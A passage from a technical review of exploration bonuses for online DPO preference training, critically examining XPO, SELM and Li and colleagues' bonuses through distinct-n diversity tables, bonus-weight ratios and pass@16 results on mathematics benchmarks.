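$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] = -H(\pi) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its responses are. The average falls if the model becomes more varied, but also if it settles on one narrow style that the reference policy rarely uses. Only the former increases the range of responses that annotators see.

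Length also affects a response's log-probability. If each token has a probability of 0.7, a response of 500 tokens has a log-probability of −178 and one of 550 tokens has −196. The longer response is about 56 million times less probable, even though each of its tokens is just as probable. Averaging the log-probability over tokens would remove most of this effect.

Even a rare response need not have an uncertain reward, especially if it is gibberish. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the coherence of responses from 0 (fully coherent) to 3 (complete nonsense). Under the usual KL penalty, the average was 1.24 for DPO and between 1.08 and 1.32 for the new bonuses. The rarer text was therefore not noticeably less coherent, though an average above 1 is surprisingly poor for all of these models.

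### Repeated phrases

Li and colleagues measured diversity with distinct-$n$, the number of different $n$-word sequences in a body of text divided by the total number of $n$-word sequences. The phrase "the cat saw the cat" contains four two-word sequences, three of them different, so its distinct-2 is 0.75.

| | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 | Distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.0189 | 0.2700 | 0.6349 | 0.8418 |
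| Linear bonus | 0.0192 | 0.2694 | 0.6323 | 0.8420 |
| Reciprocal bonus | 0.0191 | 0.2738 | 0.6401 | 0.8448 |
| Arctanh bonus | 0.0192 | 0.2730 | 0.6391 | 0.8447 |

DPO produced 842 distinct four-word sequences per thousand, and the new bonuses produced 842 to 845. The linear bonus scored below DPO on two of the four measures. Li and colleagues conclude that their bonuses lead to more diverse samples, but the differences are tiny and they don't report how much results vary between runs. The text became less likely under the reference policy while its diversity barely changed, so the models may have shifted to different text more than they broadened the range of text they produce.

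Distinct-$n$ is also a crude measure of exploration. It pools the responses to all prompts, so most of the variety comes from differences between the prompts. It can also be higher for two paraphrases of one answer than for two answers that reach opposite conclusions, because the paraphrases may share very few phrases and the opposing answers nearly all of them. The difference in conclusions usually matters more for a reward estimate.

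A more direct test of exploration would train two new models with ordinary DPO, one on comparisons collected with a bonus and one on comparisons collected without it. Because the loss would be the same, any advantage would have to come from the data. None of the four studies reports such a test. XPO's third round comes closest, since Xie and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero there and both methods minimized the ordinary DPO loss. XPO's lead grew from 1.0 to 2.0 points in that round, which may reflect better comparisons but may also be noise, since each method was run only once.

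### How small the bonuses are

The bonus weights that worked best are so small that the bonus is a minor part of training. The next table extends the earlier comparison for SELM to the other experiments. Each ratio is the weight of DPO's push on a chosen response, $\beta\,\sigma(-g)$, divided by the weight of the bonus. The ratios are calculated at the start of a round, when the implicit reward gap $g$ is zero, with $\beta$ assumed to be 0.1 throughout.

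| Experiment | $\alpha$ | DPO's initial push relative to the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| XPO, original study | 0.00001, then 0.000005, then 0 | 5,000 times, then 10,000 times |
| XPO, as a baseline for SE-POPO | 0.001, then 0.0005, then 0 | 50 times, then 100 times |
| SELM on Zephyr | 0.001 | 50 times |
| SELM on Llama 3 | 0.0001 | 500 times |

The two XPO schedules for $\alpha$ differ by a factor of 100. Yet XPO finished about two points ahead of DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 in both the original study and *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, which chose the larger $\alpha$ by tuning on that benchmark. XPO may tolerate a wide range of weights, or much of its lead may not depend on the bonus.

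In the first round of the original XPO experiment, the bonus outweighs DPO's push on a chosen response only when $g$ exceeds 9.2, where the model already predicts a preference of 99.99%. A tiny push can still add up over many steps in directions where the comparisons don't oppose it. The theory says an optimism bonus should work this way, but random drift in training could move the model in those directions just as easily.

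It is also unclear whether the bonus explains SELM's 1.5-point gain on Llama 3, where its weight was 0.0001. On Zephyr, SELM behaved much like DPO at that weight. The right weight may differ between models, but if the bonus was just as weak on Llama 3, it is hard to see how it could have caused the gain. Zhang and colleagues recommend 0.005 or 0.001 for other models and describe the method as fairly insensitive to the weight.

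Li and colleagues compare bonus weights by dividing the size of the weighted bonus by the size of the ordinary loss. Performance was stable when this ratio was between one in a million and one in a hundred. Larger bonuses interfered with learning from preferences, and smaller ones gave results like the baseline's.

Adding a constant to the bonus changes this ratio but not the training. For the 500-token response above, the term $\log\pi$ is −178. At XPO's weight of 0.00001, it contributes 0.0018 to the loss, about 0.3% of the initial DPO loss of 0.69. If the bonus is written as $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ instead, both the bonus and the ratio start at zero, but the gradient is the same. Comparing gradient sizes would avoid this problem.

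### When good responses are rare

A fine-tuned model already usually gives decent answers to ordinary chat prompts, so exploration may add little. Li and colleagues therefore built two tests in which good responses are less common.

The simpler test is a bandit problem with 1,000 options, each with its own parameter. The best option starts with a low probability. Training lasted 5,000 steps, with 64 draws per step. DPO put nearly all its probability on an inferior option, while training with each of the three new bonuses found the best one. This shows that the bonuses can work as intended, but the problem is small enough to search almost exhaustively. The 320,000 draws average 320 per option, and such coverage is impossible for long text.

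For the other test, Li and colleagues took about 17,000 mathematics problems and removed the 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B, the starting model, solved within two attempts. They trained on the remaining 12,000, using an automatic checker instead of a reward model. Each comparison paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. The table gives pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem is correct.

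| | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.8% | 57.8% | 23.2% | 56.9% |
| Linear bonus | 92.8% | 64.6% | 28.2% | 61.9% |
| Reciprocal bonus | 93.0% | 65.8% | 29.5% | 62.8% |
| Arctanh bonus | 92.8% | 64.6% | 29.4% | 62.3% |

These gains are larger than any on the chat benchmarks. They are also easier to interpret, because a checker that compares final answers does not reward style or length. The OlympiadBench result is the strongest evidence. Its percentages are consistent with a set of 675 problems, so models trained with the bonuses solved 46 to 54 more problems than the DPO model. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the gain there is fewer than two. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs for this test.

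Pass@16 suits a study of exploration because it counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct. But it can rise while accuracy on a single attempt falls. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@16 of 50%. A model that solves each problem in 10% of its attempts has a pass@16 of 81%, although 90% of its answers are wrong. Single-attempt accuracy would show whether the bonuses also improved the answer a user would normally see.

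Preference training can concentrate a model on fewer kinds of solution, which lowers pass@16. The starting model's score is therefore also needed to tell whether the bonuses led to new solutions or only preserved existing ones that DPO without bonuses made too rare to appear in 16 attempts.

The training problems were harder than average, but their solutions were not extremely rare. A problem that the model solves in 30% of attempts still has a 49% chance of passing the filter, and a problem could enter training only if a correct solution was available for the pair. By contrast, online DPO gets stuck in the theoretical example because the better response appears only four times in a million.

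Li and colleagues ran the mathematics test only for DPO and their three new bonuses, so there are no scores for XPO, VPO or SELM. The reciprocal bonus can't substitute for SELM's here either, because these runs used the usual KL penalty.
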